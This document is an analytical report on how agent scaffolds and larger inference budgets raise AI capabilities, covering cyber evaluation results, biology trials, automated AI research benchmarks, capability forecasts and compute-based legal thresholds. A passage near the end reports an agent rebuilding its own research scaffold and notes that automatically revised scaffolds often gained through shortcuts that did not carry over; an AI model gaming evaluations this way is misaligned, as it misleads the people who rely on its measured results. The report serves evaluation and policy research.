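Epoch AI lists only three estimates for improvements after pre-training. One comes from the 2023 survey. Another comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which gives a figure of threefold a year that Anthropic calls informal and does not explain. The third concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

For this third estimate, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score. By this method, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Across several models and benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central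 estimate of about 10 times.

With Anthropic's models, roughly half of the gain came from training and half from longer thinking. Neither half is scaffold progress, because training changes the weights and longer thinking uses more inference compute. The gain is still useful to compare with the LATS figure, which was also about 10. That figure comes from one programming benchmark, while reasoning models improved on about 90% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. Techniques with the same compute-equivalent gain can therefore differ greatly in how widely they help.

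The most prominent recent comparison for scaffolds, by Gundlach and colleagues, uses prices. They equate their largest saving, a hundredfold, with two years of model progress because prices fall about tenfold a year.

The comparison shows how much cheaper a task becomes, not how much training compute the gain is worth, and a cheaper agent is not necessarily more capable. The saving can be roughly converted into training compute if the user spends it on a hundred times more work per task. At Forethought's exchange rate, this would be equivalent to 10 to 100 times the pre-training compute. But the accuracy of many agents stops rising long before they have used a hundred times their usual budget, so spending the saving this way would add little capability.

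The tenfold yearly fall in prices reflects competition and cheaper hardware as well as better models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that an earlier paper by the same research group, *Price of Progress*, removed both effects and estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold saving equals a little over four years of progress instead of two.

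The hundredfold saving is also a gap between two scaffolds on one date, not a measure of how fast scaffolds improve.

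## How much do scaffolds add to dangerous capabilities?

In tests of cyberattack skills, giving agents twenty times as many tokens let them complete tasks about seven times as long with the same simple scaffold. Public evidence is much weaker on how much a better scaffold adds at a fixed token budget. This is true for cyberattacks and for two other capabilities that safety policies track, help with biological weapons and automated AI research.

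### Larger budgets in cyber tests

AISI uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a test system to retrieve hidden text. From the results it estimates a time horizon like METR's, but with a required success rate of 80% instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the standard tests use a simple scaffold and allow only 2.5 million tokens per task so that evaluators can compare models over time. On this measure, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Because the set-up stays the same from model to model, this trend is close to a pure measure of model progress.

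AISI acknowledges that these limits understate what agents can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how the time horizon changes with a larger budget:

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

At one doubling every 4.7 months, a sevenfold rise takes about 13 months. Spending more on each task therefore had about the same effect as a year of model progress. The 14-hour figure is rough, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

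Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, the capability trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time about 38% shorter. An evaluator who uses only the smaller budget will underestimate both current capability and how fast it is growing.

A small token budget holds agents back most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task takes a person, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. But individual tasks vary a lot around this pattern. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced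 in April 2026, solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens.

The larger budgets are cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

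Irregular suggests judging a budget by the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If runs cost $10 on average and a fifth succeed, each success costs $50. The cost per success is high with a very small budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

### What the scaffold contributes to these gains

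An agent can use a large token budget only if its scaffold lets it keep working after its context window fills. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The window fills after 100 steps. Because the scaffold resends the whole record at every step, the run has used about 10 million tokens by then, and the agent cannot use the other 40 million of a 50-million-token budget. AISI therefore used compaction to shorten the record. It did not report how the agents would have done without compaction, so we don't know how much of the gain depended on it.

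AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But it found that older models gained less from a larger token budget in the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use many tokens depends at least partly on the model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses results for ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models solved harder tasks, solved them more reliably, and needed fewer output tokens for tasks within their reach. The researchers call their results a lower bound because they used simple methods that work on any benchmark and did not try to find the best scaffold for each task.

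Companies that build more elaborate scaffolds report strong results, but usually without showing how much the scaffold contributed. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), a co-founder of the security company Armadin says that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Measuring what Armadin's software added would also require the same models' scores in a simple scaffold with the same budget.

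### How much of the Mythos jump came from the model?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what it called a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each skill.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

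The index does not hold the scaffold or budget constant. It draws on public leaderboards, developers' own reports and one security company's internal test. Most of the benchmarks score a single attempt, but one counts a success if any of eight attempts works, and another allows sixteen. These differences matter less when every model on a benchmark had the same set-up. The models tested on AISI's simulated networks, which produced some of the largest jumps, ran in closely similar conditions with up to 100 million tokens. Most of the jump on those networks, at least, must have come from the model.

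Model versions that share a name can also differ in capability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* already described the first version it tested as a step up over earlier models. Anthropic then supplied a newer version under the same name, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Epoch AI found that the early version was about as good as GPT-5.5 and the later one was much better. A researcher who treated both versions as the same model could easily have credited the improvement to a scaffold.

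The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations securing their software, so the model and the spending changed together. The most useful missing comparison is how many flaws older models would have found with the increased spending.

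The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-tested one, but this result gives some support to Epoch AI's view that older models were already good at finding flaws and that spending explains part of the surge.

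Mythos Preview may have saved more work in confirming flaws than in finding them. It is good at writing exploits, so it can test whether a suspected flaw is real and do some of the checking that a scaffold or a person would otherwise have to do. Both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare noted that it raised few false alarms.

### Biology: a person is not a scaffold

The best-known biology experiments test people using a model rather than an agent in a scaffold. The person decides what to ask, does the physical work, notices when something goes wrong and decides when to stop. A scaffold handles several of these tasks for an agent, and does so the same way every time, whereas a novice may do them badly.

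*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models for people with little training, but much weaker evidence about agents. The novices may have failed because they got poor advice, asked the wrong questions, or lacked practical skill. A scaffold could help with the first two problems, for example by searching the literature or checking a plan for missing steps, but the novice would still have to do the laboratory work. An agent's high score on written biology questions also does not show that it could help a novice succeed in the laboratory.

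The closest controlled evidence on scaffolds and budgets comes from medicine and general science. In the experiments above, a better scaffold helped a model search long patient histories, while the choice between two similar scaffolds hardly affected scientific work. McFadyen and colleagues found that a budget 625 times the usual size added just 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. None of these studies tested help with a biological weapon, so they are a better guide to what to look for than to the size of the effect.

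### Automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research could speed up the development of every other capability. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this work: how well a model designs good experiments and draws the right conclusions from them. The model chooses an experiment, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Every model is tested with the same coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

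Keeping the coding agent fixed means that a model cannot score higher by writing better code or by having a better coding scaffold. Differences in scores should therefore mostly reflect the models' choice and interpretation of experiments. TasteVal has eight tasks, and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two on each task. The best expert attempt on each task sets the standard:

compute multiplier = compute the expert used ÷ compute the model needs for the same score

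Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). This means it needed about 43% as much computing power for its experiments as the best expert did.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then, but their final scores still double about every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge because a small rise in score can save a lot of compute when extra compute adds little to the score, which is also why compute-equivalent gains can be so large. Suppose each doubling of experimental compute adds two points to a score. A model that scores two points higher at every budget then needs half the compute to match the expert, and one that scores six points higher needs an eighth. A forecast based only on the multiplier could therefore exaggerate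 how much more the models will achieve with a full budget.

TasteVal does not measure what a better coding agent would add. If coding agents improve at the same time, a complete research system could improve faster than these results suggest, and the two improvements might reinforce each other.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports on agents doing the company's own research tasks, but its figures cover the complete system and cannot be used to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The models, the scaffolds and the amount the company spent on each task may all have changed in those seven months.

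The tasks may have changed too. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said that the company's researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If so, the rise from 23% to 46% could understate the improvement on a fixed set of tasks. But researchers may also have learned which tasks agents do well and given them more of those, in which case the rise would overstate the improvement.

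*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If 25% was the lowest success rate for any type of task, no mix of tasks at October's rates could have produced March's overall rate of 23%. In that case, agents must have improved at some types of task, and a change in the mix cannot explain the whole rise. It is still unknown whether the model or the scaffold made them better.

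In the METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Some companies are now automating scaffold development. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the company Weco says that its agent rebuilt its own research scaffold in eight days without human help, and calls this evidence of "consistent recursive self-improvement". Such claims need testing on new problems, because the gains from automatically revised scaffolds have often come from shortcuts or extra attempts and did not carry over.

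### Does automatic checking explain the differences?

A scaffold can search and retry most usefully when something tells it which attempts worked. AISI accordingly suggests that extra compute helps most in fields such as programming, cyberattacks and mathematics, where agents can check their work. McFadyen and colleagues' results for six models on five other benchmarks allow a rough test. These are the gains from raising the budget above the level that published tests typically use:

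| Benchmark | Could agents run code? | Increase in budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Yes | 1.4 times | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software problems) | Yes | 1.9 times | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Yes | 10 times | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | No | 78 times | 11.9 | about 6 |
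| HealthBench (medical advice) | No | 625 times | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's raw gain understates its response to a larger budget, because its usual budget was already large and rose by only 1.4 times. The last column puts the increases on a common scale, although the Terminal-Bench figure is extrapolated a long way from a small change and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. On this scale, Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and HealthBench fit the prediction, but SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam do not.

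On SWE-bench Pro, most failed runs ended long before the agent ran out of tokens, because it kept submitting nearly the same answer. The ability to run code does little to help an agent that has no new approaches to try.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam depends partly on the scoring, which counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the agent had no way of knowing which one. Repeated answers added 25.2 points when agents were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they weren't. The models and scaffold were the same in both cases, so this is direct evidence that a reliable check makes retrying more valuable. Feedback helped less on SWE-bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without it, and made no clear difference on the other three benchmarks.

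On HealthBench, agents could not recognise the good answers they found. Splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, but a user would benefit only by picking the right attempt. Within a single run, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another model could choose among the answers well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a scaffold may help even without an automatic check.

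In capture-the-flag cyberattack tasks, finding the hidden text confirms success at once, and a failed attempt uses only tokens. Real networks may have defenders who notice failed attempts, but AISI's simulated networks have no active defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added defending agents to similar simulations. On one network of 15 machines, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 stopped the attack before it had taken over any of them. On another, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. Undefended tests therefore probably overstate how much retrying helps against a well-defended target.

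AI research includes both kinds of work. An experiment like those in TasteVal returns a score that the agent can use to choose its next step. Judging a research proposal is much less certain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. A scaffold that generated a hundred proposals would still need a person, or a much better judge, to find the good ones.

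## How should a forecast carry scaffold and model progress separately?

The trend in AISI's standard cyber tests shows how fast models improve in a fixed scaffold. It does not show what people will be able to do in two years with a model they download today, or how capable the best agents will be when both models and scaffolds have improved. A forecast needs a separate curve for each of these. For the best agents, though, extending a single trend in past results usually predicts better than combining separate estimates for models and scaffolds, because researchers know the total rate of improvement much more precisely than the share due to each.

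### Three curves

Lifland and colleagues distinguished three curves. Let S(m, h) be the score of the best agent that combines a model from year m with a scaffold from year h, at a fixed inference budget. If today is year 0, these are the curves:

| Curve | Score in year t | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, newer scaffolds | S(0, t) | What could people do in year t with weights released or stolen today? |
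| Newer models, fixed scaffold | S(t, 0) | How much does progress in training add? |
| Newer models and newer scaffolds | S(t, t) | What will the best agents be able to do? |

Lifland and colleagues set out to estimate the fixed-model curve. The risk from released weights can also grow in two ways that this curve leaves out. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, and falling prices let them afford more inference. Neither is scaffold progress, so a forecast for released weights should estimate them separately.

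One equation connects the curves:

S(t, t) = S(0, 0) + M + H + I

The model term M is S(t, 0) − S(0, 0), and the scaffold term H is S(0, t) − S(0, 0). The interaction I is the rest of the total change, as in the SAT experiment. It is negative if newer models already do some of what newer scaffolds add, and positive if newer scaffolds work best with newer models, as Christiano expected newer chess software to work best on bigger computers.

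A forecaster who adds the two gains assumes that I is zero. This may cause little error over a few months. But if I is proportional to M × H, and both grow steadily, I will be four times as large after two years as after one.

### How fast do models improve?

The model term covers both growth in training compute and better use of that compute. Ho and colleagues related a model's capability C, measured on their combined benchmark scale, to its training compute F:

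C = k ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. On average, k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms and data account for about 0.30 of this, which leaves 0.25 for growth in compute. This split is plausible because training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which would add 0.24 units at the same slope.

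The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Comparing a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. That rate, continued for a year, would be a 244-million-fold improvement (5^12).

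Estimates also differ because some measure how quickly other developers can catch up with an existing level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts this rate at 16- to 60-fold a year, including improvements after pre-training. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. Later models could then match them with much less compute, without any unusual advance in algorithms.

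The catch-up rate helps predict when smaller developers could train a model with a particular dangerous skill, but it is less useful for predicting what the best models will be able to do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute required for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Compute for the best models grew almost 5,000-fold over the same period, so the paper attributes most frontier progress to compute.

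Kaplan disagrees about recent years. He says algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute behind recent models in particular, they will underestimate how much algorithms have improved.

The rate of model progress can also change suddenly. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Scaffolds do not affect pretraining loss, so they cannot explain the change. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the acceleration may differ for other text.

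### A worked example

Suppose the best agent today has a time horizon of one hour. Each year, growth in training compute adds 0.25 capability units, better algorithms and data add 0.30, and better scaffolds add 0.10. The interaction is proportional to M × H and reaches −0.05 after two years if these rates hold.

The first two rates come from Ho and colleagues, assuming their figures contain no scaffold progress. The scaffold rate and the interaction are made up for illustration. At Ho and colleagues' slope, 0.10 units is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.8. The tenfold yearly rate from Lifland and colleagues would be too high here because it includes further training and rising inference budgets.

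Ho and colleagues also found that each extra capability unit goes with a time horizon about 40 times as long. Applying that relationship to scaffold gains as well gives these results after two years:

| Scenario | M | H | I | Total gain | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, newer scaffolds | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.1 hours |
| Newer models, fixed scaffold | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 58 hours |
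| Both improve | 1.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 1.25 | 101 hours |
| Both improve, but training compute stays constant | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 17 hours |
| Compute stays constant and most algorithmic progress stops | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 2.7 hours |

A forecaster who ignored scaffolds would predict a time horizon of 58 hours instead of 101, a gap that model progress alone would close in about three months. For released weights, the forecast depends entirely on the scaffold rate. The time horizon would stay at one hour if scaffolds did not improve, and would reach about nine hours if they added 0.30 units a year.

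### If training compute stops growing

If compute stays constant, the forecast depends heavily on whether algorithms keep improving. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the training-efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude, to two changes that help more at larger scales. These were the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Once developers have adopted such a change, its benefit grows only if they use more compute.

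The last row of the table therefore keeps only 12% of the yearly gain from algorithms and data. Scaffolds then supply about three-quarters of all progress. This is a pessimistic case. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, extrapolated to much larger ones, and left out reinforcement learning.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller slowdown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that help at a constant scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the effect depends on how companies measure progress. If they compare algorithms every few months, as Davidson suspects, compute changes little between comparisons,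 so its growth can explain only a small part of the gain they measure.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take a more pessimistic view. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and finding better algorithms takes experiments that also use compute. They conclude that

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

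Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Based on OpenAI's projections of its own spending, a slowdown in compute growth is estimated to delay a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. The main model assumes that extra research labour, whether human or AI, cannot make up for a shortage of compute.

It also has no scaffold term, so it counts any past gains from scaffolds as gains from compute. Suppose scaffolds caused 10% of past growth in the time horizon and keep improving at the same rate. Halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth to 55% of its previous rate, instead of 50%. If compute stopped growing, the time horizon would still grow at 10% of its previous rate.

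### Counting scaffold progress twice

Many published trends already include some scaffold progress. METR, for example, has tested some models in ReAct and others in Triframe, so its time horizons do not come from one fixed scaffold. The inference budget has changed too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced these time horizons, notes that o1 and o3 use more compute while working on a task. Ho and colleagues' capability scale also mixes scaffolds.

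In the worked example, the true gain over two years is 1.25 units. A forecaster who mistook this combined trend for model progress and added another 0.20 for scaffolds would predict a gain of 1.45 and a time horizon of about 210 hours, roughly twice the correct horizon.

One way to avoid counting the same gain twice is to start from results that all use the same scaffold, such as AISI's standard cyber tests, and then add H and I, even if I is negative. The alternative is to treat a mixed trend as the total, M + H + I, and divide it between models and scaffolds. The division may be wrong, but the total will not double-count any gain.

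### A forecast that made the split

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts performance on SWE-bench Verified separately for low and high elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast uses results from 17 models run in one simple scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor, so it is close to a fixed-scaffold curve. The high-elicitation forecast adds results from public leaderboards, where teams had used many different scaffolds. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

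Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to predict the best models' Elo ratings from their release dates. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. In the second step, they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings.

| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
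| Forecast date for reaching 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |

The paper's abstract and results give these scores, while its list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.

The low forecast was much too low. In the Vals AI results described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% in mini-SWE-agent, which is even simpler than the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used. Opus 5 solved 97% with the same scaffold. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language-model progress, dates Opus 4.5 to November 2025 and Opus 5 to July 2026, so a simple scaffold passed 90% at least a year and a half earlier than forecast.

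The high forecast was closer. Its prediction of 87% in January 2026 was probably somewhat too high, because reaching it would have required a better scaffold to add about 11 points to Opus 4.5's result, more than most comparisons of good coding scaffolds have found. But agents had passed 90% by July at the latest, close to the forecast date of March and well within the 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

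Part of the error in the low forecast came from faster model progress. Pimpale and colleagues warned that they had not accounted for reasoning models. The set-ups also differed, because their scaffold stopped every run after 50 messages. Opus 4.5 might have scored lower under that limit.

The forecasts also implied a gap of 33 points between low and high elicitation in January 2026, slightly wider than the gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instead, simple scaffolds closed most of the gap, as Vals AI's results for Opus 4.8 showed. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, cites mini-SWE-agent's score of about 74% as a sign of diminishing returns from more complex scaffolds. The gap's narrowing would be explained if elaborate scaffolds help newer models less, but neither forecast included such an interaction.

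A small gap can also mean that few people have tried to build better scaffolds. On Cybench, a test of cyberattack skills, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. They attributed the smaller gap to developers having put much less effort into scaffolds for that test. A forecaster should not take the gap as evidence that scaffolds matter less for cyberattacks.

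### One trend or two?

Pimpale and colleagues' tests on past data give some support to a single trend. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted each method to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. Predictions from release date had a typical error of 8.2 points with their best method, compared with 10.5 points for predictions from training compute. Release date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, which may be why it gave smaller errors. But when they predicted scores directly, without an intermediate measure of capability, compute did slightly better.

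These tests compared a combined trend with compute alone, not with separate model and scaffold trends. Some covered periods as short as two months. A stronger argument for a single trend is that its rate is easier to measure. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the total yearly gain in capability was 0.45 to 0.67 units, while their range for the part due to algorithms and data was 0.1 to 0.5. A forecast that adds separate estimates of M, H and I also adds their errors. If those errors are independent, their variances add.

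A forecast based on a single trend can still be wrong when the causes of progress change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Separating models from scaffolds would not have prevented the underestimate, because reasoning training is part of model progress.

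Early detection may help more. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. After an alarm, a two-by-two comparison would show whether models or scaffolds had caused the change.

The case for separate curves is strongest for released weights. In the worked example, the combined trend predicts a time horizon of 101 hours, while the released model reaches only 2.1 hours. Using the combined trend would greatly overstate what people could do with that model, though assuming that the model will never improve would understate it.

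Forecasts also need separate curves when growth in training compute slows. A trend extrapolated from years of rapid growth will probably be too high, while a forecast that ties all progress to compute will miss any continuing gains from scaffolds.

The third case is a sudden scaffold advance, which could improve many existing models at once. Its effect on a long-range forecast may be modest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example in which the time horizon starts at 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days, reaching one month after about 4.8 years. A scaffold that immediately doubled every model's time horizon would bring that date forward by only 218 days, while shortening the doubling time by a quarter would bring it forward by 1.2 years. But the scaffold would double the time horizon of models already in use as soon as people adopted it, so evaluators would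 need to retest those models without waiting for their successors.

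## What do scaffold gains mean for rules triggered by training compute?

Several laws impose duties on AI developers only when a model's training compute passes a set threshold. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so a new scaffold can make a model more capable without moving it past the threshold. Better training methods also weaken these thresholds, and have probably done so more than scaffolds so far. Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, but regulators also need a way to cover a model below the threshold that turns out to be dangerous.

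### The thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training begins. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

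California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. Its main requirements, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), are that the most advanced developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Only "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must publish a framework.

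New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California law and a third in Illinois, all of which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal law could still displace them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have done so for three years, but the main bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

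Scaffold progress affects the EU and California thresholds differently because they have different aims. The EU presumption is meant to pick out models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. A new scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change which models are the most advanced. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says includes expert-level assistance in creating a biological weapon. That is a fixed level of danger, so such a scaffold will bring more models up to it.

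### Does building a scaffold count as changing the model?

Both laws count training after the main run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The European Commission treats any later development by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects providers close to the threshold to track the total.

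Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission. If the provider had instead used a new scaffold to raise the model's scores as much as the reinforcement learning did, the total would still be 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute should instead use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.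 The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

A scaffold almost certainly fails this test, because it uses no training compute and leaves the weights unchanged. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* distinguishes adapting a model from integrating it into an AI system, and scaffold builders normally do only the second. The one-third figure is only indicative, but the underlying test still requires a modification to the model. That weakens the argument that a scaffold could meet the test by greatly increasing what the model can do. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

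EU law has other ways to take scaffolds into account. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Providers of models already in this class must also assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, which should cover risks that a new scaffold creates.

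California's *SB 53* leaves more to the developer. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. A developer could choose to treat a major new scaffold as such a change, but the law does not require this.

### A smaller model in a better scaffold

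In the earlier example, GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 at programming. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-3.5's at about a tenth of that, so only GPT-4 would exceed the EU's threshold and fall under its presumption. But the comparison was not equal, because LATS also used far more computation per problem.

A hypothetical case with equal inference budgets shows the gap more clearly. Suppose that ten times the training compute adds 15 points to a score, and that a new scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. It therefore adds 15 × log10(5), or about 10.5 points:

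| | Training compute | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| Model exactly at the EU threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 44.5% | 55.0% |
| Larger model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 49.0% | 59.5% |

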